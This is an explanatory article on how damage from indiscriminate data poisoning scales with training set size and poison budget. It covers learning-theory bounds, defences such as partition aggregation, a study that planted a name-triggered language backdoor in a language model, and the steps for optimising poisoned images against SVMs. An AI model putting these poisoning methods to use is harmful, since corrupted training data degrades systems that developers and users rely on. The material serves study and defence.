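# How damage from indiscriminate data poisoning depends on training set size and poison budget

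## What is measured: poison count, poison fraction and accuracy drop

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants the model to do worse at everything, so that a spam filter misfiles mail of every kind or an image classifier makes more mistakes on all its classes. Developers collect much of their training data from the open web and from users, and they cannot check every item. The harm that poisoning can do depends on the number of poisoned examples and the number of clean ones. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers count the poison in different ways and measure the harm against different reference models.

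### Training, testing and poisoning

Most of the experiments are on classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier's output depends on its parameters, and a large neural network has millions of them. To set them, the developer runs labeled examples through the model and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct labels a low probability. The training algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this over many passes through the data, until the loss stops falling. Test accuracy is the share of examples the trained model labels correctly in a test set, which is not used in training. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images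 in ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10%.

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. It may be an ordinary image with a wrong label. It may also be a correctly labelled image with small pixel changes computed by the attacker, in which case researchers call it a clean-label poison. Either kind affects training the same way a good example does, by adding its gradient to the average and moving the parameters towards values that fit it.

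The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack, one that disrupts other people's reliable use of a system. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, says that an indiscriminate attacker aims to cause the highest possible error on clean test samples. A targeted attacker wants errors on only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attacker plants a response that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

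Findings about triggers do not carry over to overall accuracy. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the prompt contained the name Michael. The 5,000 examples alone had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts with that name. When they held the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the effect peaked at 30% poison and vanished at both 0% and 100%. Their explanation is that the model can learn that the name matters by contrast with clean examples that lack it. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has no trigger for the model to single out, and clean examples directly counteract the poison.

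### Count, ratio and fraction

Let the clean set size *n* be the number of uncorrupted training examples, and let the poison count *k* be the number of poisoned ones. The poison ratio is *k/n*. The poison fraction is *k/(n + k)*, the poisoned share of all training examples. A poison ratio of *r* corresponds to a poison fraction of *r/(1 + r)*.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) set aside 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images as validation data, on which the attacker could measure progress. That left 35,000 clean images for training. Their 3% budget was a ratio of poisons to clean images, so it allowed 1,050 poisons. The poison fraction was therefore 1,050 divided by 36,050, or 2.9%. The ratio and the fraction are almost equal at small budgets but differ widely at large ones. For example, a ratio of 100% means as many poisons as clean images,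 which is a fraction of 50%.

Papers do not use these terms consistently. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) calls *k/n* the "poisoning fraction", although it is the ratio of poisoned to clean data. The 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues states the budget as a ratio in its main experiments but as a true fraction in an appendix on perturbed training images. A budget of "100%" therefore means that half the training set is clean in the main experiments, but that none of it is clean in the appendix.

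A percentage alone does not fully describe a poison budget. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) held the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and the attacks became more or less successful with no consistent trend. They studied targeted and backdoor attacks, so this pattern may not apply to indiscriminate ones, but their point about reporting does. Readers need to know two of the three quantities *n*, *k* and the share.

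The choice between poison count and poison fraction also involves an assumption about the attacker. Under a fixed-count threat model, the number of poisons stays the same as the training set grows. Someone who controls 1,000 documents holds 0.1% of a set of one million and 0.0001% of a set of one billion. The question of dilution is whether the damage shrinks along with that share. Under a fixed-fraction threat model, the attacker's share stays constant, so the number of poisons has to grow in proportion to the training set.

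### Adding poison and replacing clean data

An attacker can add poisoned examples to a clean training set or replace clean examples with poisoned ones. Lu and colleagues consider adding more realistic, since changing existing data usually requires breaking into the developer's database. But replacement also happens without a break-in, for instance when careless or hostile annotators mislabel existing images, or when a developer trains on a fixed amount of text and some of it is bad.

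With addition, *n* stays constant as *k* changes, whereas with replacement, each new poison also removes a clean example. The table starts from 50,000 images in both cases.

| Poison fraction | Poison ratio | Poisons to add to 50,000 clean images | Clean images left after replacement within 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5,556 | 45,000 |
| 20% | 25% | 12,500 | 40,000 |
| 50% | 100% | 50,000 | 25,000 |
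| 80% | 400% | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no finite value | impossible | 0 |

If the poison had no effect on the model, accuracy in the adding design would stay level however much poison was added. In the replacing design, accuracy would still fall, because the number of clean images would shrink from 45,000 to 25,000 to 10,000. Image classifiers usually lose little accuracy when a large training set shrinks somewhat, but a great deal when it shrinks to almost nothing. A replacement curve can therefore stay nearly level for most of its length and drop steeply at the end, even if the poison does nothing. An adding curve doesn't have this final drop, because the clean images all remain and the poison fraction never reaches 100%.

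The term "label flipping" covers both adding poisoned examples and replacing clean ones. In the version Lu and colleagues ran, the attacker adds mislabelled copies of clean images to the training set, so the correctly labelled originals remain. If the attacker flips the labels in place, those originals are lost.

Learning theory and statistics both distinguish attackers who can only add data from those who can also remove it. In learning theory, the adversary only adds points under the malicious noise model but may also remove them under the nasty noise model. An attacker who can choose which clean examples to remove can do more damage, because some examples matter more than others. In statistics, *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) makes the comparison using the breakdown value, the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate useless. It explains that mixing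 in contamination is equivalent to replacing a representative sample of the original data, whereas general replacement can affect any part of it. The breakdown value under replacement is therefore never higher than under mixing, although the two are equal for rank correlations.

### Accuracy drop and the clean-subset baseline

The accuracy drop is the clean model's test accuracy minus the poisoned model's, in percentage points. A fair measurement requires training both models from scratch in the same way. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, retrained to convergence and initialized the model for every attack with the same random seed. The drop can be negative. In the group's 2022 experiments, one network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points after an attack. Equal drops can also correspond to different relative increases in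 errors. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 70% to 65% raises it by a sixth.

Language models predict the next piece of text, and researchers often score them by perplexity, which rises as the model gives the actual text a lower probability. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) report the relative increase in perplexity on clean text from a clean model to a poisoned one with the same architecture, training schedule and total amount of text. Because the total is the same, each poisoned passage replaces a clean one, as in the replacing design.

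A comparison with a model trained on all the data in clean form gives the total cost of the attack. It cannot tell a developer whether the bad data did harm or merely failed to help. For that, one needs the clean-subset baseline: the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples the attacker did not touch. The total drop then splits into two parts:

accuracy drop = (full clean accuracy − clean-subset accuracy) + (clean-subset accuracy − poisoned accuracy)

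The first bracket is the accuracy lost from having less clean data, and the second is active harm. In an invented example, an attacker corrupts 40,000 of 50,000 images. Accuracy is 95% after training on all 50,000 clean images, 85% after training on only the 10,000 untouched images, and 80% after training on the corrupted set. Of the 15-point drop, 10 points come from lost data and 5 from active harm. If training on the corrupted set had given 88% instead, active harm would be minus 3 points, because the model would still have learned something useful from the corrupted images. A developer who deleted them would then end up with a worse model.

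When the attacker only adds poison, the untouched examples are the full clean set, so the first bracket is zero and the whole drop is active harm. When the attacker replaces data, separating the two causes requires a baseline model trained on the untouched examples alone. The appendix by Lu and colleagues on perturbed images lists accuracies as the perturbed share rises from 0% to 100%, but it doesn't include this baseline. The baseline model also needs a comparable amount of training. Training on a smaller set for the same number of epochs gives fewer parameter updates, and an undertrained model scores badly for reasons unrelated to the data it lost.

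### What the attacker knows

Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into the clean training data, the model with its training procedure, and the test data. A white-box attacker knows all three, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them. NIST places a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

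The attacker's knowledge matters because finding the most damaging poisons requires predicting the outcome of training. The attacker searches for examples that, when added to the clean training data, make the resulting model do as badly as possible on other data. An attacker who cannot see the developer's model can train a surrogate on similar data and hope that poisons designed against it transfer to the developer's model, but they may not. In tests by Lu and colleagues on handwritten digits, poisons designed against logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lowered the accuracy of that classifier by 2.79 points and that of a neural network by only 0.12. Knowing the test data also helps, though for an indiscriminate attack a separate validation set of the same kind is a reasonable substitute.

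A measured damage curve is a lower limit on the damage the same budget could do, because a stronger attack might do more. A nearly level curve may mean that the model resists poison or that the attack was weak. In the digit tests, poisons designed against a more complex network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points. Poisons designed against logistic regression itself lowered it by less, so the direct attack was not the strongest one available. White-box results are the better guide to the worst case, while black-box results are the better guide to what an ordinary outsider could do.

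### Shapes of the damage curve

At small budgets, a power law is a convenient description of damage: damage ≈ *C* × (poison fraction)^*a*. When *a* = 1, the curve is linear, so doubling the poison fraction doubles the damage. When *a* is below 1, the curve flattens because each further unit of poison lowers accuracy by less than the one before (diminishing returns). When *a* is above 1, the curve accelerates. At *a* = 2, for example, doubling the poison fraction quadruples the damage.

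Halder and colleagues prove that *a* = 2 is the normal result when the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum. For a model with one parameter, the clean loss near its minimum is approximately quadratic, with curvature *h*. If the poison has gradient *g* there and makes up a small fraction *ε* of the data, it shifts the parameter by about *εg/h*. Because the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, it rises with the square of the shift, by about *ε²g²/(2h)*. If the developer stopped training before the model reached the minimum, the clean loss still has a slope at that point, and the damage gains a term linear in *ε*.

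The theorem also requires the measured quantity to have its minimum at the clean solution. Test error need not meet that condition, because training minimises the loss and not the number of errors. As poison is added, accuracy may therefore fall linearly at first, or even rise, while the loss of the same models grows at an increasing rate.

A smooth loss allows only whole-number exponents, 1 or 2 in these cases, so a fractional exponent requires some departure from smoothness. In a regression model that Halder and colleagues solve exactly, the departure comes from rare, extreme examples that carry much of the signal, combined with a cut-off that limits the influence of any single example. The exponent depends on how much data there is. For the same kind of poison and one setting of how rare the extremes are, it is 2/3 (a flattening curve) when the number of examples grows only in proportion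 to the number of parameters, and 3/2 (an accelerating curve) when examples are plentiful.

A threshold curve stays level up to some budget and then jumps. Lu and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, derive such a threshold for an attacker who wants training to end at one particular bad set of parameters. Training stops there only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel. In logistic regression, a single poison can contribute at most about 0.28, in the paper's units, to the gradient in the relevant direction. If the clean data's average gradient is 0.14 in the opposite direction, the attacker needs at least half as many poisons as clean examples, a ratio of 50%, however the poisons are chosen. Least-squares regression has no such limit, so any positive ratio is enough.

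However, each target has its own threshold, and an attacker with a smaller budget can choose a less harmful target or get only part of the way to a more harmful one. On CIFAR-10, an attack aimed at a target with a threshold ratio of 129% already lowered accuracy by more than 13 points at a ratio of 3%. Accuracy can therefore decline gradually as the budget grows, even when each target has a sharp threshold.

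The choice of horizontal axis also affects the shape of the damage curve. Damage that is exactly linear in the poison fraction flattens when plotted against the ratio of poisoned to clean points, because raising the ratio from 100% to 200% raises the fraction only from 50% to 67%. Below about 10%, the difference is too small to see. Results at a single budget can't show the curve's shape, and two of the earlier attacks in the list that Lu and colleagues compiled in 2022 had results only at 3%.

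## The dilution argument and what learning theory proves

According to the dilution argument, a fixed number of poisoned examples does less damage as the developer collects more clean data. Learning theory supports this for an idealized learner. If the poisoned share of the training set stays constant instead, random errors only increase the amount of data the learner needs, but well-chosen errors can cause some inaccuracy that no amount of data removes.

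### Why a fixed number of poisons loses influence

Training minimises the average loss over all *n + k* examples, so each example has a weight of 1/(*n + k*), whether it is clean or poisoned. With *f* for the poison fraction, the average splits into two parts:

average loss = (1 − *f*) × average clean loss + *f* × average poison loss

If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, *f* tends to zero and the average loss over the whole set approaches the average clean loss. The parameters that minimise the whole-set loss should then approach those that minimise the clean loss.

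The 3% budget in the CIFAR-10 experiments is 1,050 poisons for 35,000 clean images. The table shows the same poisons in a set the size of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training images, and in a web-scale collection of 400 million.

| Clean images | Poison ratio with 1,050 poisons | Poisons needed for a 3% ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 3% | 1,050 |
| 1.28 million | 0.08% | 38,400 |
| 400 million | 0.00026% | 12 million |

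How much the damage falls depends on how it scales with the attacker's share. Between the first two rows, that share falls by a factor of about 36. Damage would fall by the same factor if it were linear in the share, and by a factor of about 1,300 under the quadratic law for smooth losses.

The dilution argument works only if the influence of each poisoned example is limited. Least-squares regression doesn't limit it, as Lu and colleagues showed, because an example's gradient grows with the gap between prediction and label. Averaging is the simplest case. If 999,999 clean values average 0, adding a single poisoned value of one million moves the average to 1, and the attacker can use a larger value as the data set grows. Image classifiers are less exposed because pixels have a fixed range and labels come from a fixed list.

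The dilution argument also implicitly assumes that the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million clean images show ferries. If an attacker adds 1,000 ferries labelled as trucks, only about 0.1% of the training set is poisoned, but half of the ferry images are mislabelled. The other 999,000 clean images do little to correct the error. A backdoor trigger is the extreme case, since no clean example contains it.

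This concentration limits the damage an indiscriminate attacker can do. If ferries make up 0.1% of the test images too, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. To lower accuracy by 10 points, the attacker has to cause errors on a tenth of all inputs, where there are many clean examples. The main theorem on chosen errors depends on the same trade-off.

### Random label flips and the cost in data

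Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard framework for these theorems. A learner receives random examples labeled by a true rule and picks one rule from a set of candidates. The chosen rule's error rate on new examples must be below a tolerance *e* with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) adds random labelling errors to this framework. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers, but who sometimes misses a stash or blames a traveller for contraband that someone else hid in the luggage. In the model, each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and η must be below one half because at one half the labels carry no information.

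With wrong labels in the data, perhaps no rule fits every example, so the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule with true error rate *r* disagrees with a label in two situations. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability *r*(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − *r*)η. Together:

disagreement rate = η + *r*(1 − 2η)

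Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that under this formula a rule with a higher true error always has a higher expected disagreement rate, so the true rule, with *r* = 0, has the lowest. At η = 20%, for instance, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 26%. A learner with enough data will detect the difference, so random flips don't set a minimum on the error it can reach.

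They do make the difference harder to see. Here the gap between the two rules is 6 points, when on clean data it would be 10. In general, flips shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − 2η. The random variation in a measured rate falls only with the square root of the sample size, so a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples to detect. This is why the amount of data needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². Diochnos gives a sufficient number for a finite set of *H* rules:

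number of examples ≥ 2 ln(2*H*/δ) / (*e*²(1 − 2η)²)

With a million rules, a tolerance of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 15,300 examples when flips are very rare. It rises to 42,500 at a flip rate of 20% and to 382,000 at 40%.

The factor does not depend on one particular proof. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) compares the best-known bounds for clean and noisy labels, which differ only by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) has a lower bound with the same factor for learners that receive their examples as quantum states. The bound also holds for ordinary learners, since they cannot do better than quantum ones.

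A small poison budget only slightly increases the amount of data needed. If the 1,050 poisons are randomly mislabelled images among 36,050, the flip rate is 2.9%, and by the formula the learner needs 13% more data. If they are added to 1.28 million clean images, the learner needs 0.3% more.

The theorem covers two-label problems in which every input has the same chance of a wrong label. The true rule keeps its ranking under some weaker assumptions. If the flip rate varies between inputs but stays below one half for each, the correct label is still the more common one for every input. With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, the correct label is the most common as long as fewer than 90% of labels are wrong. But if errors are concentrated on some inputs so that most of their labels are wrong in the same way, the learner cannot detect the errors.

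Letting an adversary decide whether to flip labels doesn't by itself create a floor either. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can make that choice only for examples selected at random. If the true rule is among the candidates, learning takes no more data than with random flips, because most labels for each input are still correct. A floor can arise when the attacker can choose which inputs the errors affect.

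### Chosen errors and the floor they leave

In Kearns and Li's model, from *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, each training example has a probability β of coming from an adversary, who can choose any input and any label. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any set of candidate rules, no learner can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β).

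Since β is the poison fraction, this floor equals the poison ratio, *k/n*. An attacker with one poison for every ten clean examples can therefore force an error of 10%, and the proof takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose that the real data contain only two inputs, *u* and *v*, and that 90% of clean examples are *u* and 10% are *v*.
2. Two candidate rules, A and B, both label *u* positive. Rule A labels *v* positive and rule B labels it negative. Either rule could be the true one.
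3. The attacker supplies one example in 11 and always submits *v* with the wrong label.
4. Out of every 110 examples, on average 100 are clean: 90 copies of *u*, and 10 of *v* with the correct label. The other 10 are *v* with the wrong label.
5. The learner sees *v* ten times with each label. It would see the same mixture if the other rule were true.
6. Whichever label the learner gives to *v*, it is wrong under one of the two rules, and its error in that case is 10%.

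A larger sample contains the same mixture, so it gives no more information about which rule is true. An attacker who controls more than one example in 11 can make the surplus examples honest and still produce the tie.

A matching limit applies to the damage an attacker can do to a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training examples. Suppose the best available rule makes *a* mistakes on the clean examples. After the attacker adds *k* poisons, that rule disagrees with at most *a + k* examples. The learner's chosen rule has no more disagreements than that, so it makes at most *a + k* mistakes on the *n* clean examples. The poisons therefore raise the error rate on the clean examples by at most *k/n*, whatever their design. If there are enough data for error on the clean training examples to predict error on new ones, the accuracy drop is at most about the poison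 ratio, which is the rigorous form of the dilution argument. For the 1,050 poisons, the limit is 3 percentage points with 35,000 clean images and 0.08 points with 1.28 million.

A learner that answers *v* by tossing a coin is wrong half the time under either rule, so its error is 5% instead of a possible 10%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that learners can achieve this halving in general with a reasonable amount of data. It also established the error floors for attackers who can tamper with existing examples. The percentages in the table are for a poison fraction of 5%.

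| What the attacker can do | Floor if the classifier gives a fixed answer to each input | Floor if the classifier may answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Insert arbitrary examples, without choosing which clean ones they displace | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Change the labels of chosen examples | 10% | 5% |
| Replace chosen examples | 10% | 7.5% |

Tampering does more damage per example because the attacker can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Flipping half of a group's labels makes them tie, so tampering with 5% of the data can neutralise a group that makes up 10%. The 7.5% figure applies to a learner that must handle any distribution of inputs. If the learner already knows that distribution, for instance from trustworthy unlabelled examples, the floor falls to 5%.

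The higher floors for fixed answers depend on a single input that recurs many times, like *v* in the proof. Blanc shows that without such inputs, a classifier with fixed answers can do about as well as one that randomizes its answers. Photographs rarely recur exactly, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide for image data.

Reaching a floor can also take a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* considers error rates just below the Kearns and Li limit. A learner that picks the rule disagreeing with the fewest training examples needs a number of examples that grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving the distance takes four times the data. A developer facing a constant poison fraction could therefore see accuracy improve for a long time before it levels off.

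### Fixed count or fixed fraction, random or worst-case

Together, these results give four predictions for what happens as the clean set grows, assuming the learner minimises the number of disagreements and has a correct rule among its candidates.

| | Random label flips | Worst-case poison |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | The flip rate tends to zero, and so does the extra data needed. The damage vanishes. | The floor is *k/n*, which tends to zero. The damage vanishes. |
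| Fixed fraction | The learner always needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data, but its error still tends to zero. The damage vanishes. | The floor stays at β/(1 − β). The damage remains. |

Only worst-case poison that remains a fixed fraction of the training set does harm that more data cannot remove. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes it as well established that learners can reach arbitrarily high accuracy despite random label flips, whereas the rate of adversarial noise is essentially a lower bound on their error.

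Random flips at a fixed fraction are the easiest case to misread, because an experiment at a single training set size can't show whether the accuracy drop would persist or shrink toward zero with more data. Suppose error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as in the bounds that Heinecke and Reyzin compare, and that a model trained on clean labels has an error of 1%. With 20% of labels flipped, the error would be 2.8%, an accuracy drop of 1.8 points. With ten times the data, the two errors would be 0.1% and 0.28%, so the drop would be only 0.18 points, even though the model trained on flipped labels would still make 2.8 times as many errors.

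The number of poisoned examples might also grow, but more slowly than the training set. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) cites a result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that points to dilution here too, because a learner in the PAC framework can always withstand the attack in that case. The paper also cites an attack by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody that succeeds by replacing on the order of the square root of the number of training examples. That would be roughly 1,100 examples in 1.28 million, or 0.09%.

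The two results are compatible because the attack works only if the attacker's goal had a fair chance of happening without poisoning. Random samples differ from one another by about as many examples as the attacker changes, so the attacker can turn an ordinary sample into an unlucky one. This can change the model's prediction on a borderline input, which already varies from sample to sample. A 10-point loss in overall accuracy would almost never happen by chance with a large training set, so the theorem guarantees little to an indiscriminate attacker.

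### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The floor of *k/n* does not depend on how hard the task is, although an easy task should withstand more poison than a hard one. Wang and colleagues conjectured that no defence can tolerate more than on the order of *N/m* poisons in a training set of size *N*, where *m* is the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learner can predict accurately. If a task takes 500 clean examples, a set of 50,000 could tolerate at most on the order of 100 poisons, and a set of 500,000 on the order of 1,000. The largest tolerable share stays on the order of 1/*m* as the set grows.

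The reasoning is that a random sample of *m* examples from a set of *N* containing *N/m* poisons will include about one poison on average. Any sample large enough to learn from is therefore likely to contain at least one poison.

The formal statement concerns one test input at a time and an attacker who knows the data distribution and can both insert and remove examples. This attacker can make the prediction for that input no better than a random guess with, on average, on the order of *N/m* changes.

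Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three kinds of task:

- In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find the label of each group. With *c* classes, it needs on the order of *c* clean examples, and poisoning a share on the order of 1/*c* defeats it.
- In the hardest, the label of one input carries no information about any other, so the learner has to memorise. The clean examples needed are then on the order of the number of distinct inputs, and the share that defeats the learner is on the order of one divided by that number.
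- The third has classes in the form of round, bell-shaped clouds of points. An input that is almost as close to a second cloud as to its own takes more clean data to classify and less poison to corrupt.

All three proofs also require the learner to behave reasonably, which excludes, for example, a learner that gives the same answer regardless of its training data.

A more general argument makes the rule plausible elsewhere. Suppose two possible versions of the world require different predictions on some input but produce the same data 99% of the time. A learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make data from one version look like data from the other by changing only about 1% of the training set. As the two versions become more similar, the learner needs more data and the attacker needs less poison.

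Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence Levine and Feizi had proposed earlier, reaches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. An inserted poison lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Splitting 50,000 examples into parts of 500 gives 100 models. If 80 of them vote for the correct label and 20 for another, the attacker needs about 30 poisons to produce a tie. That number grows in proportion to *N*, so the defence guarantees dilution. However, it lowers clean accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data.

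In experiments, changing *m* had about the effect the conjecture predicts. Wang and colleagues trained the separate models with stronger data augmentation, which adds randomly altered versions of each image. On CIFAR-10, the models then reached similar accuracy with half as much data, and the number of poisons the defence could provably tolerate roughly doubled. On a set of German traffic signs, the models needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and that number more than tripled. The test supports the inverse relation for this defence but cannot rule out a better one.

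The conjecture also doesn't specify constants, so "on the order of 100 poisons" could mean 10 or 1,000. Nobody knows *m* for a realistic task either, since it refers to the best possible learner, not the best available one. The conjecture therefore describes how tolerance scales, but a developer can't use it to calculate a safe number of poisons.

In indiscriminate poisoning, the lethal dose for one input is far too small to ruin the whole model. In the memorisation task, an attacker would need a separate dose for each input to spoil them all, and the total would be a constant share of the training set. The same holds in the task with *c* classes, where spoiling all of them takes *c* doses of about 1/*c* each. In both tasks, damage to overall accuracy would therefore grow roughly in proportion to the poison fraction, as it does in the Kearns and Li theorem.

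### From ideal learners to neural networks

Some differences between the theorems and real training make the theoretical damage too high, while others make it too low. Kearns and Li's proof uses a data distribution chosen to suit the attack, in which a contested input appears exactly as often as the poisons can match. Images in a real data set resemble one another, so a learner can often correct a wrong label by comparing the image with similar ones. Lu and colleagues similarly distinguish their attacks, which target data sets that occur in practice, from the theoretical literature, which mostly concerns worst-case distributions.

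The assumption of an unlimited attacker probably matters less than it seems. The attack in the proof takes no computing power because it just submits one mislabelled input repeatedly. The attacker does need to know which inputs are contested and how common they are. Removing duplicates would stop this attack, but not one that used many similar inputs.

Other differences make the theoretical estimate of damage too low. The limit of *k/n* on the accuracy drop applies to a learner that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training data, and Angluin and Laird showed that finding this rule is intractable in general. Neural networks instead minimise a smooth loss, in which one example that the model gets badly wrong can outweigh many that it gets slightly wrong. A poisoned example may therefore have more influence than it would if every disagreement counted equally.

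A large network can also fit every training label, including the poisoned ones. It then makes no mistakes on the clean training examples, so the theorem's limit on those mistakes does not usefully constrain its accuracy on new images. The 13-point drop that Lu and colleagues caused on CIFAR-10 with a 3% ratio is over four times the limit for the ideal learner. Dilution may still reduce the damage to such networks, but theorems about ideal learners do not establish how quickly.

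## Early attacks on small training sets, and the same attacks on larger ones

The attacks that made indiscriminate poisoning well known mostly targeted simple models with small training sets. In the best-known case, one poisoned image among 100 clean ones raised a classifier's error by 10 percentage points or more. When researchers later ran the same kinds of attack with more clean data, the damage was much smaller even when the ratio of poison to clean data stayed the same, so dilution cannot explain the difference.

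### A spam filter and a support vector machine

One of the first practical poisoning attacks, published in 2008, targeted SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from a user's mail which words indicate spam. The attacker sends messages that contain a whole dictionary. Once the filter trains on them as spam, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable.

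A single message of this kind affects thousands of words, and most words are rare, so few clean messages contain any one of them to offset the attack. Suppose "invoice" occurs in 0.5% of clean messages. If attack messages make up 1% of the training set and all contain the word, about two thirds of the messages with "invoice" come from the attacker. That proportion stays the same in a larger mailbox if the attacker's share stays at 1%.

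The most influential early result concerns the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained SVMs to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, but each SVM trained on only 100 of them. In the example runs, one optimised poison raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

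With one poison for 100 clean examples, the ideal learner of the previous section would make at most one extra mistake on its clean training examples. An SVM is more exposed because its boundary is a weighted sum of training examples, in which correctly classified examples far from the boundary have zero weight and misclassified ones have the maximum weight. When the two digits are easy to tell apart, most clean images therefore have zero weight, while a mislabelled poison deep in the wrong class can have the maximum.

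The single-poison figures also overstate what an attacker could usually expect. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which reports on the same attack, explains that each figure was the best of five attempts from different starting images. Without the restarts, an attacker had to control at least 4% to 6% of the training data to reach an error of 15% to 20%.

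### How an attacker optimises a poison

Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. The attack then goes through four steps:

1. Copy a training image of one digit, such as a 7, and label it as the other digit, 1.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data plus this image.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the trained model's loss on 500 validation images.
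4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this loss fastest, retrain, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

In one run, the lower stroke of the 7 gradually straightened until the image resembled a 1. The starting image is an ordinary image with its label flipped, so all the damage beyond what the label flip causes comes from the optimisation.

The third step is the hard one, because the pixels affect the validation loss only through training. It is manageable for a convex model, whose training loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Take a model with one parameter and a poison with one pixel. At the trained parameter, the slope of the training loss is zero. Let *m* be the amount by which that slope changes when the pixel value rises by one unit. The lowest point then has to move until the slope is zero again, and if the bowl has curvature *h*, it moves by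 −*m/h*. Let *v* be the slope of the validation loss with respect to the parameter. Then:

change in validation loss per unit of pixel change = −*vm/h*

In a real model, *h* is a table of curvatures with one row and one column for every parameter. According to Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, the time needed to invert this table grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A linear classifier for two digits has 785 parameters and the small neural network in their paper has more than 450,000, so inverting the network's table would take nearly 200 million times as much computation. Shortcuts avoid the full inversion, but they still require training to reach the lowest loss accurately, and developers usually stop training a network before that.

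Their back-gradient attack avoids this requirement. It trains the model for a limited number of steps, 60 in the main digit experiment, and works backwards through them to find how each pixel influenced the result. It recomputes the earlier parameters because storing them all would take too much memory. The method works for any model that learns by smooth, gradual updates, including a neural network.

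### Results with 100 to 25,000 training examples

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tried the attack on spam and malware detection, with 100 training examples and up to 20 poisons. On the spam data, a poison fraction of 15% raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%. A neural network with one hidden layer of ten units did slightly better on the spam data, with an error of up to 25%, but on the malware data it seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

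The digit recognition experiments used 1,000 training images. Adding up to 60 poisons, a ratio of 6%, almost doubled the error of logistic regression in classifying all ten digits. The paper's only test on a deeper network also used 1,000 training images, but with three digits and ten poisons. The error of this convolutional network, which scans an image for small local patterns, barely rose, while the same attack increased the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. A large training set therefore cannot explain the network's resistance.

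Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear SVMs trained on larger datasets, at a poison ratio of 3%. With 4,137 training messages from the Enron emails, about 124 poisons raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. With 25,000 IMDB film reviews, 750 poisons raised the error in telling positive reviews from negative ones from 12% to 29%. The attacker knew the test set, which is a strong assumption, but the developer also had a defence. The damage remained serious against all five defences tested, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of each class before training.

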